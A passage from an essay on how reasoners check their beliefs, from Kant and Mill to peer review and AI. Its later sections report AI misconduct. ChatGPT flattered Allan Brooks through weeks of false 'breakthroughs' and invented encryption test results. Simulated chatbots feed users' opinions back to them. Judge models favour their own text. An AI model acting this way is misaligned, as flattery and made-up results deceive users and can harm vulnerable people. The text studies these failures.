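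However, the agent never overturned a hypothesis to which it had initially given a probability above 70%. The researchers note that it may have given high probabilities only to good ideas, or it may have judged the ideas it favored too leniently. The register records how each probability changed, but the agent still interpreted the evidence itself.

### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

Wood learned more from removing the prism than he could have from watching Blondlot work. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a similar test of AI agents, using 18 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a dataset recording how active genes were in many individual cells. One question asks which of four genes identifies the cells that line blood vessels in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1, which is much more active in those cells than in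 others.

For each question, Zhang and Li made three altered copies of the data.

1. In the first, they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the samples, which left the evidence as it was.
2. In the second, they withdrew the evidence, in this case by deleting PECAM1.
3. In the third, they reversed the evidence by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, another of the four options, so that the data now pointed to PAX7.

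For each question, they chose in advance a statistic that settled the answer, and used it to confirm that every change to the data had worked. The agents started afresh on each copy and did not know that anyone had altered the data. An answer counted as grounded if the agent was right on the original data, changed its answer or objected when the evidence was gone, and followed the evidence when it was reversed.

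| Model | Right with the data | Right with no data | Followed reversed evidence | Right and grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

On average, the Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% without it, but only 41% of their answers were both right and grounded. The harmless changes rarely changed an answer, so the agents weren't just being erratic. When Opus 5.5 received the hamstring data without PECAM1, it noticed that the gene was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

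The agent could reasonably choose by elimination, because the other three genes were still in the data and it could see that none of them fitted. The questions also forced it to choose. When Zhang and Li added an option saying that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of the runs with withdrawn evidence and in none of those with the original data. The 41% therefore understates how much the agents used the data. The reversed copies are a fairer test because the data in them favoured a different option, which the Claude agents chose in 61% of the runs.

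An agent might also have good reason to distrust reversed data. In another question, Zhang and Li moved the activity of a gene called RHO from the rods of the eye, where it belongs, to the cones. Sonnet 5 attributed the conflict to a mislabelled column and answered "rods" from general knowledge of biology. The data were indeed wrong, but most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Zhang and Li also object that the agents questioned data only when it contradicted the expected answer, which leaves errors that support that answer undetected.

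Zhang and Li tested whether prior knowledge was competing with the data by replacing the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes. The evidence stayed the same, but the agents could no longer recall what each gene does.

| Claude agents, ten questions | Gene names shown | Gene names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the data | 94% | 91% |
| Right with no data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
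| Right and grounded | 39% | 69% |

The agents could analyse the data all along, and they nearly always followed the data when they had nothing else to go on. Hiding the names may also have removed other helpful hints, so competition from prior knowledge is probably a large part of the explanation but may not be all of it.

Zhang and Li give a short proof that a grader who sees only the original run can't tell a grounded answer from an ungrounded one. Suppose an agent would change its answer if the evidence were reversed. A second agent could do exactly the same things with the original data, yet keep its answer if the evidence were reversed. Because their records of the original run are identical, the grader must give both agents the same mark, although only the first agent's answer depends on the evidence.

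A careful analysis in the log can still make it more likely that the answer came from the data. If the agent is a ten-line program that averages a column of figures, anyone can read the program and see what it would do with different figures. Nobody can yet read a language model that way, so the practical test is to change the data and run the model again.

The usual way of marking these questions even discourages answers based on the data. The official answer stays the same when the data change, so an agent that followed reversed evidence lost marks. Zhang and Li also gave language models the official answer and had them grade the runs. These graders made the same mistake, but did better when told to give low marks to any answer that the agent's own analysis didn't support.

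Zhang and Li used only 18 questions. The benchmark has 193, but a single statistic could settle only 22 of them, and they dropped four of those because the data didn't support the official answer. The figures for individual models are therefore rough. For Opus 5.5, the 95% interval for following reversed evidence runs from 39% to 80%. The ranking of the models could easily change with more questions, but every model showed the gap between accuracy and grounding. Zhang and Li also tried four problems with invented data, where the agents had little to remember. On those problems, the agents' answers changed with the data about as consistently as repeated runs agreed with each other, but few of the answers were accurate.

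### How people treat unwelcome evidence

People also judge evidence partly by whether they like its conclusion. Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against, two made-up studies of whether it deterred murder. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they introduced the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. For half of the students, the first study found that the penalty deterred murder and the second found that it didn't, and for the others the results were swapped. Students judged the same method sound or flawed depending on which side it helped, which the researchers called biased assimilation. After reading both studies, the students also said they had become more convinced of their original views.

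The first of these findings has held up well. Peter Ditto and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 51 experiments on more than 18,000 participants, and found that people on the left and the right both judged information more favourably when it supported their side, and to a similar degree. The bias was moderate, with an average correlation of about 0.25.

The second finding, that mixed evidence drives people further apart, has held up less well in later studies. Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993) found that people said their views had become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but measurements taken before and after showed no such change. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) ran three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People on both sides tended to move slightly towards whatever evidence they read. So people discount unwelcome evidence,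 but they usually give it some weight.

Discounting contrary evidence can be reasonable. Someone with good grounds for a belief should suspect a study that contradicts it, much as Sonnet 5 suspected the RHO column. Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted this, but they objected that the students then used the evidence to strengthen the belief that had led them to read it that way. A supporter of the death penalty gave the opposing study a low rating because she believed in deterrence, then believed in deterrence more firmly because the studies, as she had rated them, supported it. She had counted her own opinion as new evidence, as Roxanne did with her gauge.

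Readers can avoid this by judging a study's method before they know its result. Some journals now do so by accepting papers, called registered reports, before the researchers collect any data. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose the new format for their riskier ideas, which would explain some of the gap. But editors and reviewers can't favour positive results when they accept a registered report, because they decide before there are any results.

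## Checking by other people

In his *Anthropology* (1798), Immanuel Kant gives the example of a man who hears a faint ringing and can't tell whether it comes from distant bells or is only in his ears. Listening harder won't settle the matter, because he would be using the same ears, so he asks other people whether they hear it too.

Kant calls someone who sees no need to test his judgements in this way a "logical egoist". Such a person might ask about the bells, but he doesn't ask about his opinions. Kant thought that even mathematicians need the test. If able colleagues didn't agree with their results, they too would have to fear that they had gone wrong somewhere. (Hume's mathematician grew more confident when her friends approved her proof.)

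### Conviction and persuasion

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant distinguishes two ways of holding a claim to be true. Someone is convinced if the grounds for his belief would be valid for anyone who can reason. He is merely persuaded if his grounds lie in something peculiar to him, such as a wish or a habit, which he mistakes for an objective reason. *Some Remarks About the Difference Between Überzeugung and Überredung* (Martinez, 2023) explains that a person can't easily tell on his own which state he is in. He has to give his reasons to somebody else and see whether that person accepts them too. If so, Kant thinks the claim can be presumed true, because the people differ and what they share is the thing they are judging. The presumption can be wrong, since people can also share a prejudice.

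Hammer's *Critique of the Public Sphere* gives one of Kant's examples of such a private cause, self-love, which leads people to judge other people's principles critically and assume that their own are good. Hammer adds that the test works only if listeners can object and have their objections heard. A lecturer whose audience may not ask questions has communicated his reasons without testing them. Kant defended free publication on similar grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Kant's Account of Reason* quotes his warning that without "freedom of the pen" people lose a great means of testing their own judgements.

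Kant also allowed two tests that a person can begin alone. One is to ask himself whether his reasons would convince other people. The other is to consider how much he would bet, since a man who sounds completely certain may be willing to stake one ducat but not ten. The bet shows only how sure he is, and he may still be wrong. Imagined listeners are less useful than real ones because they can raise only the objections he thinks of himself.

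Scholars disagree about how much thinking involves other people in Kant's account. Schreiber (2025), in *Egoism and Sociability in the Kantian Public Sphere*, finds an "intrinsic monologism" in Kant's model of intellectual community, while *Kant and the Enlightenment's Contribution to Social Epistemology* (2012) rejects the view that Enlightenment philosophy was essentially individualist. Kant told people to think for themselves and considered deference to experts a prejudice. In his view, other people help test a judgement, but the thinker still has to make it.

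### Why facts need discussion

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill observes that everyone admits to being fallible but few people take precautions against it. People who distrust their own judgement, he writes, usually trust "the world" instead, meaning their own party, church or class. He says the same causes that make a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Such a man has checked his beliefs only with people who were likely to agree with him.

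Mill thought that people correct their mistakes by experience and discussion, and that experience alone is not enough: "There must be discussion, to show how experience is to be interpreted." The philosopher Helen Longino gives an example in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). Researchers who assume that men's hunting drove human evolution interpret chipped stones from an early human site as hunting tools. Those who assume it was women's gathering interpret the same stones as tools for digging up and preparing plants. A researcher who takes the first assumption for granted can study the stones for years without noticing that she has made it, but someone who holds the second will point it out.

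Mill argues that people may rely on an opinion if others have had every opportunity to refute it and have failed. He considers the objection that governments raise taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, so they might as well suppress opinions on fallible judgement too. He answers that acting on an opinion leaves others free to show that it is wrong, whereas silencing its critics doesn't. This applies premise 1 of the argument against self-verification to debate, because an opinion gains no support from going unrefuted if nobody was allowed to criticise it. Mill's example of a well-tested theory was Newton's. In the year *On Liberty* appeared, Le Verrier reported an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory turned out not to explain.

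In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), the American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce attacked Descartes's idea that whatever a person is clearly convinced of is true. He thought it "most pernicious" to make single individuals absolute judges of truth. He joked that the metaphysicians who followed Descartes agreed only that metaphysics was far more certain than physics. In the successful sciences, a theory stays on probation until the people who study it agree. If disciplined and candid minds examine a theory carefully and refuse to accept it, its author should start to doubt it.

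Peirce went on to define reality by what a community of inquirers would finally agree on, given enough information and time. *Science Beyond the Self* reports that he later called this "the social theory of reality". The definition doesn't make any present consensus true, because the community has no fixed limits and its inquiry has no set end. But it fits poorly with facts that have left no trace. If somebody burned a letter in 1850 and nobody counted the words, no future inquiry will discover how many there were, but there was surely a right answer. Peirce's advice to the author of a rejected theory is sound whether or not we accept his definition.

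Longino is more specific about what a community needs if its criticism is to do any good. She gives four conditions.

1. There are recognised places to publish criticism, and the community values it alongside original research.
2. People respond to criticism, and over time their beliefs change because of it.
3. Critics and defenders share some public standards, so that an objection can be relevant to what both sides care about.
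4. Qualified people have equal intellectual authority, so that nobody's view wins because of their power, and nobody's goes unheard because of their sex or race.

The fourth condition is the most disputed. A medical journal can't give a novice the same hearing as an experienced trial statistician, and Longino later called the equality "tempered" to allow for differences in expertise. The second condition helps limit endless disputes because it also applies to critics. A critic who keeps repeating an objection after receiving a good answer isn't responding to criticism either.

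Someone who brings no new data can therefore still add a great deal. She may have trouble with a different step of the proof or question an assumption that the author made without noticing. She also has no stake in the claim, and the experiments on selective laziness showed that people judge an argument more strictly when they think it is a stranger's.

### Groups that solve what their members can't

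Peter Wason, who devised the 2, 4, 6 puzzle, also invented a problem with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7. Nothing behind the 4 can break the rule, but a vowel behind the 7 would.

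David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave a problem of this kind to 143 American undergraduates. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% chose the right cards. The rest worked in 20 groups of five or six, and 75% of the groups got it right.

One explanation is that a larger group is more likely to include somebody who knows the answer. If each member has a 9% chance of solving the problem, about 40% of groups this size would include a solver, well short of the 75% that succeeded. Moshman and Geil concluded that the groups had often built the solution together, with one person raising a difficulty and another seeing what followed from it. The comparison is rough because the 9% represents only three students. If the true individual rate were 20%, about 70% of the groups would include a solver.

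A group might also get the right answer because its most confident member happens to be right and the others give in. Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier (2014) set out to separate the effect of confidence from the effect of arguments. In one of their problems, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

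In two of the experiments, participants gave an answer and then read an argument against it that gave no sign of how confident its author was. Many who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and hardly anyone did the reverse. Confident participants changed their minds as readily as unsure ones. In two other experiments, adults and ten-year-olds solved problems alone, then in groups, and then alone again. A member who had the right answer nearly always convinced the group, even when somebody else was more confident. Afterwards, many of those who had changed their minds solved a similar problem unaided, so they must have understood the argument.

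These problems have answers that one person can prove to another in a minute. Discussion is much less reliable when nobody can prove the answer and the members start out on the same side. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) put residents of Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and residents of conservative Colorado Springs into separate small groups of like-minded people to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, their private opinions were more extreme and closer to those of the rest of their group. They had heard plenty of reasons from other people, but most supported what they already thought.

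### Did reasoning evolve for argument?

In a 2011 paper and a 2017 book, *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Dan Sperber set out a theory based on the contrast between people's poor reasoning alone and their better reasoning in groups. They argue that reasoning evolved for social purposes, so that people could justify themselves, convince others, and judge the arguments others use on them. The traditional view, by contrast, is that people reason to correct their intuitions and reach better beliefs.

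On this theory, finding reasons mainly for one's own side is not a defect, because an advocate needs such reasons. Starting with a weak argument also makes sense. If the listener accepts it, the speaker has saved effort, and if she objects, he learns which point he needs to defend. The listener has reason to be more demanding, because she might be misled. So when people disagree, each looks for the weaknesses that the other has neglected. A person reasoning alone has nobody to look for them, and becomes more confident without becoming more accurate.

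The psychologist Jonathan Evans objected that people also reason to plan, by imagining the results of actions they have never taken. A hunter who works out from tracks where an animal has gone may have nobody to persuade. Another possible explanation of the evidence is that people examine their own arguments less strictly because thinking is tiring and their own conclusions already seem right to them. Mercier and Sperber reply that their theory predicts the whole pattern, including people's good judgement of others' arguments, which general laziness would not explain. Experiments on modern students can't settle what happened in prehistory. But the advice to show one's argument to somebody who disagrees rests on the experiments, so it would still hold if the evolutionary theory were wrong.

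### When agreement is evidence

Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a large group of independent voters is almost sure to be right if each is right more often than not, gives the best case for counting opinions. If three voters choose between two answers independently, and each is right with probability p, then

P(majority of three is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that all three are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. At p = 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time. If p is below a half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, so at p = 0.4 a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

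The theorem fails if the voters get their information from the same place. Suppose a newspaper is right on some question 70% of the time, and each of its readers remembers what it printed 90% of the time and otherwise gives the opposite answer. A single reader is then right 66% of the time. If 101 people were right that often and erred independently, their majority would almost never be wrong. But a majority of three readers of this newspaper is right 69% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 70% of the time. Voting lets the readers establish what the newspaper printed, but it can't make them right more often than the newspaper is.

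Unanimous agreement can even be a bad sign, as Lachlan Gunn and colleagues showed in 2016 with calculations about police line-ups. Suppose a suspect stands in a line of six people and, before any witness looks, is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Each witness picks him half the time if he is guilty and a sixth of the time if he is innocent. There is also a 1% chance that the line-up is flawed, for example because only the suspect has red hair, and in that case every witness picks him. The table shows how likely he is to be guilty if every witness picks him.

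| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that he is guilty | 74% | 87% | 90% | 80% | 52% |

Even if the suspect were guilty, ten witnesses who are each right half the time would all independently pick him in only about one in a thousand line-ups. If they all pick him, a faulty line-up is the more likely explanation, in which case their agreement is no evidence about his guilt. The Talmud has a similar idea in its rule that a court acquits a defendant if all the judges vote to convict.

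Agreement is also hardly any evidence that a claim is true when people weren't free to disagree, as when ten colleagues would each have lost their jobs for objecting.

### How observers fail

People can lose their independence as soon as they hear somebody else's answer. In experiments that Solomon Asch published in the 1950s, a student sat with a group and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People working alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. But the rest of the group were working for Asch, and on most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. Students went along with the group on about 37% of those rounds, though about a quarter of the students never did.

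Errors fell sharply when students could write their answers down privately, which means many of them had known the right answer but hadn't wanted to say it. Errors also fell to about a quarter of their former level when one other person in the group gave the right answer. Someone who wants to know what a committee thinks should therefore collect its members' judgements in writing before anybody speaks.

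Some groups appoint a member to argue against the majority. Mill approvingly mentions the devil's advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed to argue against making someone a saint. But he also wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found some support for preferring sincere opponents. Groups with a real dissenter came up with more original ideas than groups in which a member only played the part.

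Scientific journals rely on a more formal check, peer review, in which experts read a paper before the editor decides whether to publish it. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested how well it works by planting nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers about medical trials and sending them to 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. On average, the reviewers found 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper and about three in the last. A short training course made little difference. The error they caught most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper noticed it.

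A reviewer who finds 2.6 of nine errors misses 71% of them. If two reviewers missed errors independently, together they would miss about half. In practice they probably miss more, because some errors are harder for everyone to find. Reviewers also see only the manuscript, so they can notice that a method is biased but usually can't know if the author has left something out.

Peirce imagines a doctor who reports that a patient with cholera was bled and recovered by the next morning. This is some evidence for bleeding. But Peirce says the inference "would lose all its validity" if the doctor knew of a hundred other trials and didn't mention how they went. Every sentence of the report could still be true, and every reviewer could still approve it.

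Another researcher can get around this problem by running the study again. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), a group of about 270 researchers, repeated 100 peer-reviewed studies from three leading psychology journals, generally with the original materials and in consultation with the original authors. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the replications found one, and the replications' effects were about half as large on average.

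Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (2016) replied that some replications differed too much from the originals. One original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. A failed replication raises Duhem's question of which assumption was wrong, which researchers can answer by testing the one they suspect. Charles Ebersole and colleagues (2020) did this with ten of the disputed cases. They improved the procedures with expert advice, used many more participants, and ran the improved versions alongside those from the first replications. The improved versions did no better, so poor copying doesn't explain most of those failures.

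Psychologists seem to have had some idea which findings were weak. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) let researchers bet on the results of 41 of the replications before they were known, and the market prices correctly predicted 71% of the outcomes. These doubts hadn't kept the papers out of the journals. Perhaps researchers express doubts more freely when they have money at stake.

### The lone dissenter

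Checking by other people is valuable, but a person whom everybody rejects need not give up. Mill begins his case with such a person. If all mankind except one held an opinion, he writes, they would have no more right to silence that person than that person would have to silence them. He reminds his readers that the Athenians who condemned Socrates honestly thought him guilty.

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. Most geologists rejected the idea, and his critics correctly pointed out that the forces he suggested were far too weak to move a continent. Wegener died in 1930. Most geologists came to accept the idea only in the 1960s, persuaded by evidence from the ocean floor that nobody had in his lifetime.

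People remember Wegener because his theory was eventually accepted, but nobody keeps a list of the dissenters who were wrong. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 people who challenge a well-tested theory are right, and that experts reject 95% of the wrong challenges and half of the right ones. The experts then reject about 945 people, five of whom are right. Each of the 945 should think it very unlikely that he is one of the five, which supports Peirce's advice. But a community that silenced all 945 would lose five discoveries, which supports Mill's. The two are compatible, because a person can doubt his own theory and still look for evidence that would persuade the others.

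### Disagreement between equals

Experts who reject a novice's theory usually know more than he does. It is harder to judge a disagreement between two people who are equally well informed and equally able. The philosopher David Christensen (2007) imagines two friends at a group dinner who both work out each person's share of the bill in their heads. They have done this many times and been right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 and the other gets $45. How confident should the first friend still be in $43?

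Christensen thinks she should be about as confident in her friend's answer of $45 as in her own answer of $43. If each friend is right 90% of the time and they err independently, they will disagree in at most 19 of every 100 cases, on average: nine where she is right, nine where he is right, and one where both are wrong. His answer therefore lowers her chance of being right from 90% to about 47%. If he had also said $43, her chance would have risen to more than 99%, since two people rarely make the same mistake.

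Adam Elga (2007) defends a general version of this called the equal weight view. Before the meal, the first friend would have said that if they disagreed, each was equally likely to be right. Now that they do disagree, she can't favour her own answer merely because it is hers. If she did so at every dinner, she could test her arithmetic the way Roxanne tests her fuel gauge. She would count each past disagreement as one in which she was probably right, and conclude that she is better at arithmetic than he is, although nobody ever checked a bill.

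Thomas Kelly (2005, 2010) objects that the equal weight view leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the first friend added correctly and the second made a mistake. The bill supports $43, and Kelly thinks this should still count for something. He also imagines two people who both reach a wildly overconfident conclusion on poor evidence. If only their opinions mattered, each could cite the other's opinion as support and keep believing the conclusion, although neither had a good reason to begin with.

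The problem with Kelly's view is that a person who has added wrongly also thinks she has added correctly. Christensen therefore asks people to judge who is more likely to be wrong without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Under this rule, a person can sometimes keep her own answer. If the second friend says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, the first can tell that he is wrong without trusting her own sum. But on some questions, such as whether morality is objective, two people may disagree about so much that they have little basis left for judging each other's reliability.

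Critics also argue that the equal weight view undermines itself. Able philosophers reject it, so its defenders should, by their own rule, lose confidence in it. Elga replied in 2010 that the view should not apply to disagreements about itself, because a rule for weighing opinions is incoherent if following it means switching to a different rule. Many philosophers find this exception too convenient.

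The friends at dinner can settle their disagreement by adding up the bill again on paper, item by item, and comparing their figures until they find where they differ. If both had forgotten the wine and said $45, they would have paid without noticing the mistake.

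## When the second opinion comes from a chatbot

The friends at dinner can check each other because they added up the bill separately. Someone with nobody to ask can now ask a chatbot, which was trained on far more text than any friend has read and took no part in the original reasoning. But this counts as asking another observer only to the extent that the chatbot's answer doesn't depend on what the user has already said.

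Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. This comes partly from training in which developers adjust a model to produce more of the kinds of replies that people rate highly. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) studied a large set of such ratings and found that agreeing with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. The assistants they tested also often gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it.

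### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living outside Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, follows the conversation through a transcript of more than 3,000 pages. Brooks said that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours on a theory called chronoarithmics, in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT told him the theory could break the encryption that protects banks and that he had to warn the authorities.

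Brooks had not finished high school, and he was doubtful from the first night. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. It would presumably have done the same if the theory had been true, so the checks together had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

ChatGPT also reported test results. At first it wrote real programs to attack encryption, but when these made little progress, it claimed successes that had not happened. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the newspaper, noticed that it confused the technical meanings of words with looser ones. Brooks didn't know enough mathematics to notice this.

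He did consult other people, but his friends knew no more about the subject than he did, and several became excited too. His brother told him to snap out of it, but ChatGPT sympathetically explained why his brother couldn't understand. Hardly any of the experts he wrote to replied. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), one cryptographer sent him puzzles to crack with the new theory, then stopped responding. The puzzles were the best test anyone offered him, because someone else had set them and ChatGPT's praise couldn't help him solve them.

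Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, finally changed Brooks's mind. Milton reports that he had consulted Gemini once before, with leading questions, and it had replied that he would be a genius if the theory worked. On 24 May he described the discovery more neutrally, as a hypothetical, and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks spent half an hour copying each chatbot's replies to the other until ChatGPT admitted that it had made up the results.

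Starting fresh seems to have mattered more than using a different company's model. The New York Times gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude short extracts from the middle of Brooks's conversation and asked each for the next reply. Both confirmed his breakthroughs, much as ChatGPT had. When Gemini rejected his claim in the fresh conversation, it had not worked through the theory. It had only Brooks's description, and probably relied on how unlikely it is that an amateur with a chatbot would break modern encryption. That was enough to reject such an extreme claim, but it would be little help with a subtle one.

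Brooks is now suing OpenAI. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic. If the psychiatrist is right, the case is weak evidence of how a chatbot affects people who are well.

### How flattery can mislead a careful user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations to test whether a chatbot could mislead someone who reasons perfectly. The simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, such as "vaccines are safe", and at first considers it equally likely to be true or false. The claim is true. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

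1. The user states an opinion. If she thinks the claim is 70% likely, she affirms it with a probability of 70% and otherwise denies it.
2. The bot collects two facts that bear on the claim, such as two of the day's headlines. Each fact supports the claim with a probability of 3/5. If the claim were false, the probability would be 2/5.
3. The bot chooses what to report. With probability π, it flatters her by reporting whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent something. Otherwise it picks one of the facts at random and reports it truthfully.
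4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

At first, the user assumes that the bot always picks its facts at random. A reply against the claim is then 1.5 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true (3/5 divided by 2/5), so

odds that the claim is false = 1.5^(replies against − replies in favour)

She becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once the replies against the claim outnumber the others by 12, because 1.5¹² is about 130. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

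Spirals were very rare when the bot never flattered (the settings imply a rate below 0.8%). The rate was significantly higher when the bot flattered in one reply out of ten, and it reached half of all conversations when every reply was flattery. A few early replies against the claim make the user more likely to deny it, and the bot then supports her denial. If the bot only flatters, its replies contain no information about vaccines, so she is as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth. A bot that invented things at random, regardless of her opinion, caused fewer spirals.

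Chandra and colleagues then restricted the bot to reporting true facts. This made spirals rarer but did not stop them, because the bot could still choose which of its two facts to mention. When the user denies the claim, at least one of the two facts supports her denial 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. The settings imply that once she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, a bot that flatters whenever it can will tend to make her even more sure. About 15% of users would eventually become 99% sure of it.

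In another version, the user knew how the bot worked and had to estimate how often it flattered her. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when 10% to 50% of the replies were flattery. Above 50%, she usually noticed the flattery. A bot that could report only true facts misled this user more often than one that could also invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that flattery is harder to detect when the bot selects from real facts.

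The "ideal Bayesians" of the title are therefore two kinds of user. One reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the bot and spirals half the time. The other knows that the bot may flatter her, and Bayes' rule limits how often she can be badly wrong. When a claim is true, she becomes 99% sure that it is false in at most one conversation out of 99, averaged over all the rates of flattery she considers possible. In the model, then, a warning protects users very well, though Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small rate of spiraling matters when a billion people use chatbots.

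It may protect real people less well. Brooks came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him and carried on, as did Eugene Torres, an accountant who became convinced in 2025 that he was living in a false universe. On the other hand, the simulated user gets information only from the bot. She can't open a newspaper, ask a doctor or try a second chatbot, so the simulation omits the kind of outside information that eventually rescued Brooks.

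Nobody knows what value of π is realistic, either. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% from Aaron Fanous and colleagues (2025), but that study measured how often models changed an answer after a user disputed it, and most of those changes corrected a wrong answer.

### Is anyone else in the conversation?

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux*, or madness of two, for a delusion that one person picks up from another. *Folie à 1* argues that when a chatbot is involved, there is only one person. On this account, the user is trusting herself, but the model's humanlike manner leads her to believe she is trusting the model.

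This describes Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT fairly well, since ChatGPT mostly developed his own ideas and praised them. It doesn't describe Gemini's answer, which was not something he already believed or wanted to hear. A chatbot's training text comes from many people, and its reply can contradict the user if the question doesn't push it towards agreement.

Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, puts more weight on the companionship a chatbot provides. Vennells explains in *When AI Becomes a Co-Author of Your Delusions* that a notebook or a search engine can also contain a person's false beliefs, but a chatbot affirms them like a social partner, which makes them feel shared. If Osler is right, users are likely to count the chatbot's agreement as a second opinion even when it only repeats their own.

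In a related argument, *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025) considers testimony, or what we learn by taking someone's word for it. TsviBT argues that people who assert something stake some of their reputation on it. Others can ask them what they meant, remember how often they have been right, and trace a claim back to whoever first made it. TsviBT argues that a model's text has no author who believes the claim and will answer for it, so people shouldn't publish such text as if someone had written it.

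Readers of the essay objected that models can answer questions about what they have written, run programs and correct themselves. One also pointed out that some texts don't need a trustworthy author. For example, the Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. If a chatbot produced a number that disproved this and was easy to check, the number would be as valuable as if a person had found it. But a collection of veterans' memories of war crimes would be worthless if a chatbot had made them up.

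A model's answer can also be evidence without being testimony. A thermometer can't vouch for its reading, but people rely on thermometers because they have compared them with others. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, takes a similar view of models, arguing that they can reliably pass on information that people have already established but can't justify it by reflection. The comparison fails when a model's answer depends on who is asking, because a thermometer's reading isn't affected by what its user hopes to see.

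### When one model judges another

Developers often use one model to grade another's work, which keeps the user's hopes from influencing the grade but introduces other biases. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 judge summaries of news articles. The models tended to score their own summaries above others that human readers considered equally good. They could also often tell which summaries were their own. When the researchers trained them to recognise their own text better, they favoured it more.

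Those models are now old. A model's preference for its own work also isn't always a bias, because a strong model may have written the better answer. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two possibilities using questions with known answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, mostly with good reason. But when they were wrong, they were also more likely than weaker models to prefer their own answer to a correct one. Having the models reason at length before judging reduced the problem.

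When the judge is a model from another company, it cannot favour the text as its own, although models from different companies still share many errors. The physicist Stephen Hsu of Michigan State University used several models in this way for *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025), published in *Physics Letters B*. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu says that the main idea came from GPT-5 and that he had one copy of a model propose each step while another checked it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, he worked with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max, and added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final checks.

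### The dispute over Hsu's paper

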